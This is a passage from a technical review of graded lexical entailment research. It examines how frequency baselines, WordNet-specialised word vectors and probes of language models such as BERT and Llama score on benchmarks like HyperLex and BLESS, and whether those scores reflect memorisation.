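| Gaussian embeddings, best version | 0.206 | 0.192 | 0.209 |
| Paragram+CF | 0.320 | 0.267 | 0.629 |
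| One rater against the others' average | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.862 |

All the methods fell far short of human agreement. The directional measures, designed for entailment, scored between 0.15 and 0.18, well below a formula based almost entirely on word frequency.

### Why a frequency count did better

Apart from a small constant, the frequency score is

s(x, y) = 1 − freq(x) / freq(y)

A pair whose words have a low cosine similarity scores zero instead. If "motorcycle" occurs 1,000 times and "vehicle" 5,000 times, then (motorcycle, vehicle) scores 1 − 1,000/5,000 = 0.8, and the reversed pair scores 1 − 5,000/1,000 = −4.

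Vulić and colleagues suggest that frequency works because people write more often about typical members of a category. But this would make the formula less accurate, because it gives a lower score when x is more frequent. If "cat" is more common than "mongoose", the formula ranks (mongoose, animal) above (cat, animal), while people rated (mongoose, animal) 8.33 and (cat, animal) 10.0.

A better explanation is that category words tend to be more frequent than the words for their members, so the formula often gets the direction right. Vulić and colleagues tested direction separately on 940 true hypernym pairs with ratings of at least 7. The first column of the table shows how often each method chose the right word as the hypernym. The second shows how well its scores matched the ratings of the same pairs.

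| Method | Direction, share correct | Rating, Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency ratio | 0.760 | 0.089 |
| Weeds precision | 0.700 | −0.072 |
| invCL | 0.696 | 0.036 |
| SLQS | 0.747 | 0.088 |
| SLQS with a similarity check | 0.749 | 0.163 |
| Order embeddings | 0.578 | 0.048 |

Frequency was the best predictor of direction but barely predicted which true pairs people rate highest. Any method would have low correlations here, because all the ratings lie between 7 and 10 and small disagreements between raters matter more. Even so, the frequency ratio's correlation of 0.279 on the full set seems to come mostly from separating broad groups of pairs, not from grading the members of a category.

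The inclusion measures probably detect much of the same signal, but less reliably. A frequent word occurs in more contexts, so its contexts are more likely to include those of a rarer word, whether or not it is that word's hypernym. *More than just Frequency?* (2021) compared such measures on the direction task in English and German. The predictions of Weeds precision, invCL and a variant of SLQS overlapped strongly and mostly matched those of word frequency. The original SLQS's predictions differed more from those of frequency, so it may use other information about generality.

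### How much credit similarity earns

Paragram+CF, scored with cosine, did best overall on HyperLex, although cosine is symmetric, giving a pair and its reverse the same score. HyperLex therefore penalises symmetric methods less than one might expect from a benchmark for a directional relation, because they lose marks only where it contains both orders of a pair and people rated the two orders differently.

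Vulić and colleagues argue that HyperLex still measures something different from similarity. On SimLex-999, a benchmark of similarity ratings, Paragram+CF reached a correlation of 0.742 with human ratings, higher than the average correlation between two human raters (0.673). On HyperLex it reached only 0.320. People also rated "mouse" and "rat" 7.78 for similarity, but only 2.22 for whether a mouse is a type of rat.

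The argument is much stronger for nouns than for verbs. Paragram+CF scored 0.267 on nouns and 0.629 on verbs. In the table of average ratings, verb synonyms rate higher than verb hypernyms at any distance, and reversed verb pairs one link apart still average 6.45, so ranking verbs by similarity comes fairly close to the human ranking.

Some synonyms have very high ratings among nouns too, such as (foe, enemy) at 9.72 and (summit, peak) at 9.58. Every foe is an enemy, so "foe" does entail "enemy" and the high rating is reasonable. But the entailment also holds in reverse, so a method can get full credit for such a pair without being able to detect which of two words is more general.

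### Training on the ratings

HyperLex is large enough to train a model on, and Vulić and colleagues provide both a random split and a lexical split. The random split has 1,831 training pairs and 655 test pairs. The lexical split has 1,133 and 269, because it discards 43% of the dataset to keep the training and test vocabularies separate.

They trained linear regressions to predict the ratings from concat, diff or the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared error. Ridge regression also penalises large weights:

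minimise Σ(predicted rating − human rating)² + λ · Σ(weight)²

The constant λ controls the strength of the penalty. Ridge consistently did better, which is unsurprising because concat has 600 weights and the smaller training set has only 1,133 pairs.

The original paper shows the regression scores only as bars, but *Scoring Lexical Entailment with a Supervised Directional Similarity Network* (Rei, Gerz and Vulić, 2018) gives the numbers for the best configurations. The skip-gram vectors in this table use grammatical contexts.

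| Method | Random split | Lexical split |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency ratio | 0.299 | 0.199 |
| Skip-gram, cosine | 0.250 | 0.253 |
| Skip-gram, ridge regression on concat | 0.539 | 0.399 |
| Paragram+CF, cosine | 0.346 | 0.453 |
| Paragram+CF, ridge regression on products | 0.386 | 0.439 |

Training more than doubled the score of the skip-gram vectors under the random split. Under the lexical split, the advantage of training over cosine fell by about half, from 0.289 to 0.146. Seeing the test words during training therefore seems to account for a good part of the gain, but not all of it.

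Most other regressions did worse on new words. Almost all the least-squares models and many of the ridge models scored no higher than vectors that had not been trained on the ratings. With Paragram+CF, even the best ridge model scored 0.014 below plain cosine, though a gap that small means little with 269 test pairs.

Vulić and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to lexical memorisation and partly to the smaller training set. The test pairs also differ, with verbs making up 26% of the lexical test set and 17% of the random one. The larger share of verbs favours similarity-based vectors and helps explain why the cosine of Paragram+CF rose from 0.346 to 0.453. Even the frequency ratio, which does not use the training pairs, fell by 0.100.

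Individual predictions, like the earlier one for (plant, animal), are clearer evidence of a shortcut. They come from regressions on concatenated skip-gram vectors, and Vulić and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem.

| Pair | Human rating | Least squares | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| (mammal, animal) | 10.0 | 7.14 | 7.43 |
| (plant, animal) | 0.13 | 6.95 | 7.39 |
| (rib, animal) | 0.35 | 6.94 | 7.08 |
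| (animal, mammal) | 1.25 | 6.61 | 4.99 |
| (fungus, plant) | 4.75 | 7.94 | 7.51 |
| (foot, plant) | 0.42 | 7.86 | 6.05 |
| (dinner, food) | 4.85 | 9.36 | 8.63 |

For the three pairs that end in "animal", the human ratings cover almost the whole scale, but the least-squares predictions differ by only 0.20. Ridge regression distinguishes "foot" from "fungus" somewhat better, but it still rates "foot" above the midpoint of the scale as a type of plant.

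Mismatched pairs such as (plant, animal) penalise this shortcut, but HyperLex's unrelated pairs also include some like (nun, softball) and (chimney, swan), which a model can reject because the second word doesn't look like a category. Vulić and colleagues did not test a regression on y alone, so it's unclear how close to 0.539 a model could get without using x.

The lexical split doesn't solve the problem of direction either. Its two highest scores, 0.453 and 0.439, come from symmetric methods, cosine and a linear regression on products.

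### A comparison that depends on order

Rei and colleagues designed a neural network that compares the two words without treating them as interchangeable. It first uses each word to filter the other:

x′ = x ⊙ σ(Ay + a)

y′ = y ⊙ σ(Bx + b)

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1. The network learns A, B, a and b. For (seal, animal), it can use "animal" to suppress the parts of the vector for "seal" that are unrelated to nature, such as those from wax seals. It then passes x′ and y′ through separate layers, multiplies the results entry by entry and converts them into a rating. Because the two layers have different weights, reversing the pair changes the prediction.

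The network scored 0.658 under the random split and 0.475 under the lexical split, compared with 0.539 and 0.399 for the concat regression using the same kind of skip-gram vectors. Modelling how the words interact therefore seems to help with new words too, although the network is also more flexible in other ways. The network's score under the lexical split was only slightly above the 0.453 that Paragram+CF achieved with cosine alone.

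Rei and colleagues then added ten measures of similarity and context overlap, several of them directional, calculated from a large collection of British English. This raised the scores to 0.671 and 0.495. Extra training on relations from WordNet and a paraphrase database raised them to 0.692 and 0.544.

Even that last version made errors that suggest it was relying on similarity. It predicted 8.00 for (kid, parent), which people rated 0.52, and Rei and colleagues attribute this to the similar contexts of the two words. It also predicted only 3.69 for (autumn, season), which people rated 9.77. But it predicted 0.84 for (wing, airplane), close to the human rating of 1.03, so it could score at least some pairs of closely related words low.

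### Other languages

Researchers have since extended graded entailment beyond English. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Graded Lexical Entailment* (Vulić, Ponzetto and Glavaš, 2019) introduced three new datasets in single languages and six that pair words from different languages. *SemEval-2020 Task 2* (Glavaš, Vulić and colleagues, 2020) was a shared task in which research teams tested their systems on the same data, for both yes/no and graded entailment. Cross-lingual pairs make it harder for a model to rely on x and y occurring together in ordinary text, but they don't by themselves prevent it from learning that a particular word in another language usually names a category.

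## Do vectors trained on WordNet learn entailment or store it?

Word vectors made from text alone score poorly on HyperLex, so several research groups have trained vectors on WordNet's type-of links or adjusted text-based vectors to fit those links. These specialised vectors score much higher, but nearly all the words in the benchmarks are also in WordNet, so a high score may only mean that the vectors reproduce the links they were fitted to. Specialised vectors can store facts about words in the vectors themselves, much as the classifiers that Levy and colleagues tested could store them in their weights.

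### Four ways to encode direction

Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, gave each WordNet concept 50 numbers, none of them negative. Training penalises a pair when any number in y's vector is larger than the matching one in x's:

E(x, y) = ‖max(0, y − x)‖²

Suppose "dog" is (3, 2, 4), "animal" is (1, 2, 0) and "vehicle" is (0, 3, 1). The penalty for (dog, animal) is zero because no number in "animal" exceeds the corresponding number in "dog". The reversed pair has a penalty of 2² + 4² = 20. The pair (dog, vehicle) has a penalty of 1 because of its second number, so the test compares the two words and not just how general each one is. The test is also transitive. If no number increases from "poodle" to "dog" or from "dog" to "animal", none increases from "poodle" to "animal".

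Poincaré embeddings use the hyperbolic ball that Le and colleagues later applied to pattern data. Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, trained them on 743,241 links between 82,115 WordNet nouns, without any text. Training pulls linked nouns together and ignores the direction of the link. General words still tend to end up near the centre, because they have links to many other words and the centre is fairly close to everything. To score a pair, Nickel and Kiela combined the distance d between the words with their distances from the centre:

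score(x, y) = −(1 + α(‖y‖ − ‖x‖)) · d(x, y)

They intended the α term to penalise pairs in which y is the more specific word, and set α to 1,000. With that setting, if y is closer to the centre than x by more than 0.001, the bracket becomes negative and the score rises with the distance between the two words. Among these correctly ordered pairs, the printed formula therefore gives unrelated words higher scores than related ones.

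The other two methods also use text. Nguyen, Köper and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical Embeddings for Hypernymy Detection and Directionality*, added WordNet relations to the training of skip-gram vectors. Their model, HyperVec, makes hypernym pairs similar and gives the hypernym the longer vector. The score multiplies the cosine by the ratio of the lengths:

HyperScore(x, y) = cos(x, y) · ‖y‖ / ‖x‖

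LEAR, which Vulić and Mrkšić (2017) introduced in *Specialising Word Vectors for Lexical Entailment*, adjusts vectors that already exist. It pulls synonyms and hypernym pairs together, pushes antonyms apart and lengthens the vectors of hypernyms. The distance for a pair has a symmetric part and a directional part, and a lower total means stronger entailment:

distance(x, y) = 1 − cos(x, y) + (‖x‖ − ‖y‖) / (‖x‖ + ‖y‖)

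After training, the vector for "dog" had a length of 2.64, "animal" 11.91 and "vehicle" 7.78. The cosines in this example are invented:

| Pair | 1 − cosine | Length term | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (dog, animal) | 0.20 | −0.64 | −0.44 |
| (animal, dog) | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| (dog, vehicle) | 0.90 | −0.49 | 0.41 |

The length term alone has the same weakness as a linear classifier, because it scores each word separately. It ranks pairs by ‖x‖/‖y‖, which gives the same order as log‖x‖ − log‖y‖. Only the cosine can rule out (dog, vehicle). But LEAR's cosine no longer measures only shared contexts, because training raised it for every pair on the WordNet list.

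### The scores

The table gives accuracy on three tasks based on BLESS, and Spearman correlations on HyperLex. The direction task uses 1,337 true pairs. In WBLESS, a program has to separate true pairs from reversed pairs, co-hyponyms, parts and unrelated words. In BIBLESS, it also has to identify reversed pairs as a separate class.

| Vectors | BLESS direction | WBLESS | BIBLESS | HyperLex, all | HyperLex, nouns |
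|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram, not specialised | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.205 | 0.182 |
| Order embeddings | – | – | – | 0.191 | 0.195 |
| Poincaré | – | 0.86 | – | – | 0.512 |
| HyperVec | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.540 | – |
| LEAR | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.686 | 0.705 |

Order embeddings do badly on HyperLex, although they were also trained on WordNet. Vulić and colleagues point out that these vectors were built for yes/no detection, not graded judgements.

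Vulić and Mrkšić also trained LEAR with one of its two main parts removed at a time. On WBLESS, accuracy was 0.912 with both parts, 0.867 without the step that pulls hypernym pairs together and 0.687 without the length term. On HyperLex, the correlations for the same three versions were 0.686, 0.529 and 0.469. Performance therefore depends mainly on the length term on WBLESS, but on both parts on HyperLex.

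### How much of the test was in the training data?

Vendrov and colleagues held back 4,000 of 838,073 WordNet links for testing and made false pairs by replacing one concept with a random one. Order embeddings classified 90.6% of the test pairs correctly. But a program that learned nothing and only deduced links, such as (dog, animal) from (dog, mammal) and (mammal, animal), reached 88.2%, because the training links already implied most of the held-back ones. Vendrov and colleagues describe the mapping from concepts to vectors as "simply a lookup table", so the method has no vector for a concept outside WordNet.

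Nickel and Kiela also held back links. Their vectors had only five numbers per noun and reached a mean average precision of 0.825 on those links, about the same as the 0.823 for recovering links when none were held back. Again, many of the held-back links probably follow from the others, so the score may overstate how well the vectors generalise. It shows that they can complete a hierarchy of known words, which is useful but different from placing a new word in it.

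Storing the hierarchy doesn't require hyperbolic space either. Nickel and Kiela reported a precision of only 0.14 for Euclidean vectors of 50 numbers, compared with 0.86 for Poincaré vectors. Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, reran the experiment and got 0.889 for Euclidean vectors and 0.893 for Poincaré vectors. They suspect that the original run confined the Euclidean vectors to a ball of radius 1, since that restriction cut their own Euclidean result to 0.106. With only five numbers per noun, Poincaré vectors still did far better, scoring 0.856 against 0.027. Bansal and Benton note that this test measures capacity, not generalisation. Fifty numbers for each of 82,115 nouns make about 4.1 million numbers, which is more than enough to store 743,241 links.

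LEAR's training list contains 1,545,630 hypernym pairs, including indirect ones such as (corgi, animal). *Generalized Tuning of Distributional Word Vectors for Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Lexical Entailment* (Glavaš and Vulić, 2019) reports that the full training relations cover 99.8% of the words in HyperLex. The relations should also include nearly all of HyperLex's hypernym pairs, because Vulić and colleagues used WordNet to choose those pairs. The relations also cover every word in the BLESS tasks, according to *Specializing Distributional Vectors of All Words for Lexical Entailment* (Kamath, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2019).

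Vulić and Mrkšić checked whether LEAR goes beyond its list by comparing it with simply looking pairs up in WordNet. Lookup had an accuracy of 0.82 on direction and 0.80 on detection, compared with 0.96 and 0.92 for LEAR, so LEAR gets many unlisted pairs right. It can do this because the length of a word's vector depends on all the word's listed relations, so two words can have vectors of suitable lengths even if WordNet doesn't link them. As with the held-back links, LEAR is generalising to new pairs of familiar words.

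### Hiding the test words

Glavaš and Vulić directly tested how LEAR and their own method, GLEN, handle words missing from the training relations. They chose a random share of the HyperLex words, removed every training relation that contained any other HyperLex word, and trained both methods on the rest. LEAR changes only the vectors of words in its training relations. GLEN uses the relations to train a neural network that turns any ordinary vector into a specialised one, so it can specialise the whole vocabulary.

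| HyperLex words allowed in training | LEAR | GLEN |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.174 | 0.481 |
| 10% | 0.188 | 0.485 |
| 30% | 0.273 | 0.478 |
| 50% | 0.438 | 0.474 |
| 70% | 0.548 | 0.506 |
| 90% | 0.634 | 0.504 |
| 100% | 0.682 | 0.520 |

When none of the test words are in the training data, LEAR leaves their vectors unchanged and so scores the same as the original vectors. Its whole gain of 0.508 depends on training on the test words. GLEN gains 0.307 over the original vectors without training on any of them, and only another 0.039 when all of them are included. So LEAR's high score comes mostly from storing entailment for the words it was trained on, while most of GLEN's gain comes from a rule that carries over to new words. GLEN scores lower than LEAR on words in the training data because it uses one network for the whole vocabulary and can't adjust each word separately.

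Kamath and colleagues ran a similar test on the BLESS tasks. Their method, POSTLE, trains a network to imitate LEAR: the input is a word's original vector and the target is its LEAR vector. Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2018) had used this approach for similarity. The better version of POSTLE adds a second network that tries to tell the imitations from real LEAR vectors, which pushes the first network to produce more realistic ones. These are the accuracies with skip-gram vectors:

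| Method | Direction | WBLESS | BIBLESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAR, test words in training | 0.957 | 0.905 | 0.872 |
| LEAR, no test words in training | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.381 |
| POSTLE, no test words in training | 0.942 | 0.832 | 0.757 |

POSTLE loses almost nothing on direction but loses more on the two tasks that also require recognising whether the words are related. One would expect this if the network mainly learns how general a word is, which the earlier classifiers could also recognise in new words.

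GLEN and POSTLE both transform each word in a pair independently of the other, so anything they learn about the pair must be expressed through the lengths of the two transformed vectors and the cosine between them. That is enough to reject many crossed pairs, but KSIM and Roller and Erk's model relied on the same combination of generality and similarity.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind on HyperVec. They limited the training relations to those for the 200 BLESS concepts and measured average precision on three other datasets. The second column again shows the rough chance level.

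| Dataset | Share of true pairs | Best unsupervised measure | HyperVec, BLESS concepts only | HyperVec, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVALution | 0.27 | 0.353 | 0.390 | 0.538 |
| Lenci/Benotto | 0.39 | 0.382 | 0.448 | 0.574 |
| Weeds 2014 | 0.50 | 0.441 | 0.585 | 0.850 |

HyperVec still beat the unsupervised measures, so it learned something from a small list. But on the Weeds set, its advantage over chance fell from about 0.35 to less than 0.09. Some of that drop must come from having fewer examples of any kind, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the loss of familiar words.

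### Other languages

GLEN and POSTLE can also specialise vectors in a language without its own WordNet. This involves mapping the foreign vectors into the English space, for example with 5,000 translated words, and then applying the network trained on English. GLEN averaged 80.6% accuracy in a direction task that paired English with French, Russian and Arabic, compared with 56.9% for the best earlier method. In a task that mixed true pairs with co-hyponyms, its accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 65.7%.

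These are large gains, but the tests are easier than they seem. The vector for the French word for "dog" is close to the vector for the English word, which the network has already seen in its training relations, so the network has usually been trained on the concept behind a new word. Neither task contains crossed pairs, so a program could solve the direction task, and most of the co-hyponym task, by judging only how general each word is.

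POSTLE's test on Spanish and French had a wider mix of false pairs, including part-whole pairs, synonyms and antonyms. The better version of POSTLE had an average precision between 0.75 and 0.79, compared with about 0.5 for random scores. The original vectors did worse than random, at 0.362 for Spanish and 0.387 for French, probably because synonyms have a higher cosine than hypernym pairs.

### Training a classifier on specialised vectors

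A classifier trained on HyperLex ratings might do better with specialised vectors. Camacho-Collados, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2019), in *Relational Word Embeddings*, tested this on the part of the lexical split that their vocabulary covered. They compared fastText, a version of skip-gram that also uses the letters within words, with two sets of fastText vectors adjusted to fit dictionaries and with their own relational vectors, which need no dictionary. To make the relational vectors, they averaged the vectors of the words that occur between two related words in text, then trained a new vector for each word so that a network could predict that average from the new vectors of the two words.

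| Vectors | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Relational vectors | 0.384 |
| fastText | 0.358 |
| Retrofitting (WordNet) | 0.289 |
| Attract-Repel (WordNet and two other resources) | 0.289 |

Both sets of adjusted vectors did worse than plain fastText, even though WordNet had probably supplied relations for most of the test words. Camacho-Collados and colleagues did not test LEAR, so this doesn't show that it would fail. They think similarity, which Retrofitting and Attract-Repel are designed to capture, is less relevant on this split. That explanation fits poorly with the earlier result for Paragram+CF, which is also designed for similarity and reached 0.453 on the full lexical test set using cosine alone. The classifier may have failed to use the similarity information in the vectors.

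The network by Rei and colleagues uses WordNet to train only the weights that all words share, leaving the word vectors unchanged. This gives it less opportunity to store facts about each word. Before training on the HyperLex ratings, it makes one pass through 102,586 positive and 42,958 negative pairs from WordNet and a paraphrase database, with at most ten WordNet examples per word. Those pairs have only yes/no labels, so this first stage only pushes each prediction to the correct side of the scale's midpoint.

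Rei and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 25% over the best earlier correlation. The gain was 28% under the random split and 20% under the lexical split. The 20% figure is less certain, because the lexical split only keeps test words out of the HyperLex training pairs, and they do not mention removing those words from the extra WordNet pairs. Without the extra pairs, the gain under the lexical split was only 9%.

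Their experiment on the HypeNet dataset avoids this problem because they added no extra pairs to it. F1 was 0.907 under the random split and 0.842 under the lexical split, where the HypeNet model had reached 0.700 and Roller and Erk's model 0.811. A network can therefore learn to classify many pairs of new words from ordinary vectors, at least when the false pairs resemble those in training.

### Scoring entailment without vectors

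If specialised vectors get their scores by storing WordNet, using WordNet directly should work just as well. The first attempts did worse, with a best correlation of only 0.234 on HyperLex. Vulić and Mrkšić took this as a sign that WordNet is more useful for training vectors than for direct lookup. *WordNet Is All You Need* (Renner, Denis and Gilleron, 2023) showed that the low correlation was due to the formula used to compute scores from WordNet.

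They start from the information content of a concept s:

IC(s) = log(1 / P(s))

In the simpler version of the method, P(s) is the share of all WordNet concepts that are s itself or lie below it. General concepts have a large share and so a low information content. The score adds a similarity term and a term for the loss of specificity:

score(x, y) = 2 · IC(c) / (IC(x) + IC(y)) + 1 − IC(y) / IC(x)

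Here c is the most specific category that contains both x and y. Suppose a hierarchy has 1,024 concepts. "Animal" and "vehicle" each cover 64 of them, and "dog" and "cat" cover four each. With logarithms to base 2, the information content is 4 for the first two and 8 for the others. If "animal" is the most specific category shared by dogs and cats, and dogs and vehicles share only the root, the scores are:

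| Pair | Similarity | Loss of specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (dog, animal) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.17 |
| (animal, dog) | 0.67 | −1.00 | −0.33 |
| (dog, cat) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (dog, vehicle) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The true pair scores well above the reversed pair, the co-hyponym and the crossed pair. For words with several meanings, the method picks the pair of meanings with the highest similarity, so "plant" means a factory when paired with "building".

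This version had a correlation of 0.753 on the whole of HyperLex, and a version that also counts how often words occur in Wikipedia reached 0.744. Neither version was trained, and both beat LEAR's 0.686. The choice of meanings matters, because averaging over all of them cut the score from 0.744 to 0.467. LEAR has only one vector per word, so it doesn't allow this choice.

Renner and colleagues report 0.605 on the random test split and 0.636 on the lexical one. The random-split score is lower than the 0.692 that the network by Rei and colleagues had already reached. It is also lower than the method's 0.744 on the whole dataset. The random split is a quarter of that dataset, and the difference is too large to be sampling error, but Renner and colleagues do not explain it.

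Even so, the result changes how to interpret a high HyperLex score. Average ratings in HyperLex differ greatly between the WordNet relations, so much of the ranking can be predicted by looking up each pair's relation in WordNet. A score of 0.7 from vectors trained on WordNet is therefore no evidence that word vectors learn entailment from text, or that vectors are needed at all.

### When a stored lexicon is enough

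Storing entailments is acceptable if the aim is a working program. A search engine can look up in WordNet whether a jaguar is a mammal, and would gain nothing by inferring it from contexts. Kovács, Gémes and colleagues (2020), in *BMEAUT at SemEval-2020 Task 2*, combined a simple WordNet method with rules that use Wiktionary definitions, and got top scores on the English and Italian data of the shared task. Using definitions is another way to extend a lexicon, and it works for any word a dictionary defines.

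The case for vectors is strongest for words that no resource lists. The method by Renner and colleagues can't score these words, and LEAR leaves their vectors unchanged. Glavaš and Vulić argue that the lower rows of their table, where LEAR wins, are unrealistic because the training relations will rarely include nearly every word in a real application. This is a fair point in favour of GLEN and POSTLE, and it means that LEAR's headline scores overstate how well it would do in practice.

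A program could sensibly use WordNet for the words it covers and a method like POSTLE for the rest. How well this would work depends on what errors are acceptable in the application. POSTLE's accuracy of 0.832 is on WBLESS, a balanced set, but a program that searches a whole vocabulary for types of animal will encounter far more false pairs than true ones, so even a small error rate could produce more wrong answers than correct ones. Vulić and Mrkšić left tests on real language tasks for later work, and the GLEN and POSTLE experiments also used only benchmarks.

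## Do language models represent the relation, or repeat the same shortcut?

Word2vec and similar methods give each word a single vector, wherever it occurs. A language model, which learns to predict words from the surrounding text, computes a new vector for each occurrence, so "plant" gets one vector in a sentence about a factory and another in a sentence about a garden. Researchers can also put both words of a pair into one input, so that the model can compare them before a classifier receives any vectors.

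### How a language model can compare two words

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates a word's vector with information from other words. The amount it takes from another word depends on the dot product of two vectors, one computed from each word. Attention therefore multiplies features of x by features of y, which a linear classifier on concat cannot do.

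Researchers usually look for the result with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the model's internal vectors. If x and y come from separate sentences, the score of a linear probe is still a sum of two parts:

s(x, y) = u · h(x) + v · h(y) + b

Here h(x) is the vector that the model computes for x. The earlier argument about crossed pairs applies in full. If both words are in the same input, the score becomes

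s(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

and h(x, y) may already contain the result of a comparison, so even a linear probe could accept (dog, animal) and (chair, furniture) and reject both crossed pairs.

A probe is still a supervised classifier, and it can memorise words or learn to recognise words that name categories. It needs the same controls as the 2015 classifiers, such as test words not seen in training, random vectors for comparison and false pairs with plausible categories.

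Early results on BERT, a language model from 2018, showed how much the first control matters. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) reports that a probe trained by Ravichander and colleagues (2020) was over 90% accurate when x but not y had appeared in its training data, and under 60% accurate when neither had. The paper also describes two tests without a probe, in which BERT had to fill in the hypernym in a sentence. In the test by Ravichander and colleagues, BERT's accuracy fell from 68% to 44% when they made x plural. Hanna and Mareček (2021) used several phrasings based on Hearst patterns, and BERT got at most 48% of the hypernyms right. Filling in a word is harder than judging a given pair, because any word in BERT's vocabulary is a possible answer.

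### Probing with both words in one sentence

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp took 1,000 WordNet pairs for each of four relations (hypernymy, hyponymy, synonymy and antonymy) and 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together". At each layer of the model, they averaged the vectors across the whole sentence and trained a linear probe to choose among the five classes. The training and test pairs shared no words, not even in different grammatical forms.

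At the best layer, the probe recognised 54% of hypernymy pairs with Pythia-70M, 56% with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 75% with Llama 3.1 8B. For hyponymy, the figures were 58%, 64% and 84%. Guessing would get 20% right. The probe's scores are slightly inflated because Diera and Scherp chose the best layer by its test accuracy.

The combination of cues described earlier could explain the results, although memorised words can't. The unrelated pairs were random, such as (dog, table), so a probe could do well by detecting whether the two words are related and which one is more general.

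Diera and Scherp next tested whether probes recognise the direction of the relation. They made one test set from the hypernymy, hyponymy and random pairs, and a second in which they reversed each pair and swapped the labels "hypernymy" and "hyponymy". A probe that recognises direction should do equally well on both. The table gives accuracy at the best layer.

| Pairs | Order | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
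|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | Original | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Hypernymy | Reversed | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Hyponymy | Original | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Hyponymy | Reversed | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Random | Original | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Random | Reversed | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

A probe that ignored order would give a pair the same label in either order, so its two accuracies for a relation could not add up to more than 1. The accuracies of the probe on Llama add up to 1.69 for hypernymy and 1.54 for hyponymy. The probe therefore uses order, at least if the two accuracies in each sum come from the same layer.

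Diera and Scherp interpret the larger drop for hyponymy as a bias towards hypernymy in the models, but the drop may come partly from their data. Reversed hyponymy pairs are hypernymy pairs, so if the two sets differed only in word order, the reversed pairs should be as easy as the original hypernymy pairs. With Llama they were much harder (0.65 against 0.88). The sets probably contain different kinds of words, and the probe may have learned some of that difference along with the relation.

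Diera and Scherp also looked for which parts of the vectors affected the probe's labels. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 32,768. For each relation, they selected the features with the largest probe weights (256 for Llama). Adding the hypernymy features to unrelated pairs raised the share that the probe labelled as hypernymy by 69 percentage points. Removing them from hypernymy pairs changed the label of 35%. For hyponymy, the figures were 75 points and 41%. In GPT-2, adding a relation's features raised its share by at most 9 points.

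This experiment is weaker evidence than its large effects make it seem, because changing the features with the largest weights in a probe should change the probe's answer. Diera and Scherp did not measure whether it also changes what the model writes, and they limit their claims accordingly. The probe also depended on the wording. In a new sentence frame, "A occurs with B", Llama's accuracy averaged over layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47, although it did not fall at the best layer.

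### Probing words from separate sentences

In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao and colleagues took nouns from a collection of articles in which annotators had marked the WordNet sense of every word. They excluded pairs that occurred in the same sentence, so the model computed the vector for x without seeing y. To let the probe compare the vectors, they gave it a matrix W for each relation r:

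score for r = h(x)ᵀ W h(y)

This is the same weighted sum of products that a quadratic classifier can learn. The probe classified each pair as one of six relations or as unrelated.

Cao and colleagues divided the words into four groups, tested on one group at a time and trained on the rest, discarding any pair that mixed training and test words. They repeated this ten times with different divisions. They also trained probes on random vectors and subtracted those scores from the scores for the real vectors, so a zero in this table means the real vectors did no better than random ones.

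| Score minus random-vector score | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, unrelated pairs | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| F1, hypernymy | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Hypernymy, correct in both orders | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| F1, indirect hypernymy | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.15 |

ModernBERT is a newer relative of BERT, and LLaDA fills in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Llama's vectors contain more usable information about hypernymy than fastText's, which don't depend on context. But Llama's F1 for hypernymy before the subtraction was only 0.49, and labelling every pair as hypernymy would score about 0.44, judging by the class sizes. The probe classified only a quarter of hypernymy pairs correctly in both orders.

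The last row shows the results of a transitivity test. Cao and colleagues trained the probe only on directly linked pairs, such as (robin, bird), and tested it on indirectly linked ones, such as (robin, animal). Llama's advantage over random vectors shrank as the number of links between the two words grew, and disappeared at nine links. Earlier studies had found better transitivity in BERT, but their probes had also been trained on indirectly linked pairs.

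To locate the information, Cao and colleagues removed either the word itself or its context from the vectors. For Llama, removing the word lowered the hypernymy F1 by 0.17, and removing the context lowered it by 0.06. For pairs correct in both orders, the losses were 0.17 and 0.02. Information about direction therefore came almost entirely from the word itself, as expected if the probe was using each word's generality.

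Low scores here don't prove that the vectors lack the relation. Llama's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so W has nearly 17 million weights for each relation, but the dataset has only 3,571 pairs of word senses for hypernymy. Like the quadratic classifiers of 2015, the probe has too few examples for its number of weights. Cao and colleagues also used only the final layer for their main results.

Diera and Scherp got much better results with the same Llama model when they put both words in one sentence. They used balanced classes and measured accuracy, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast is consistent with the algebra, since the model could compare the words itself in their setup.

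### Asking the model

A researcher can also ask the model about a word pair directly, without training a probe classifier, but the answer may depend on how the question is worded.

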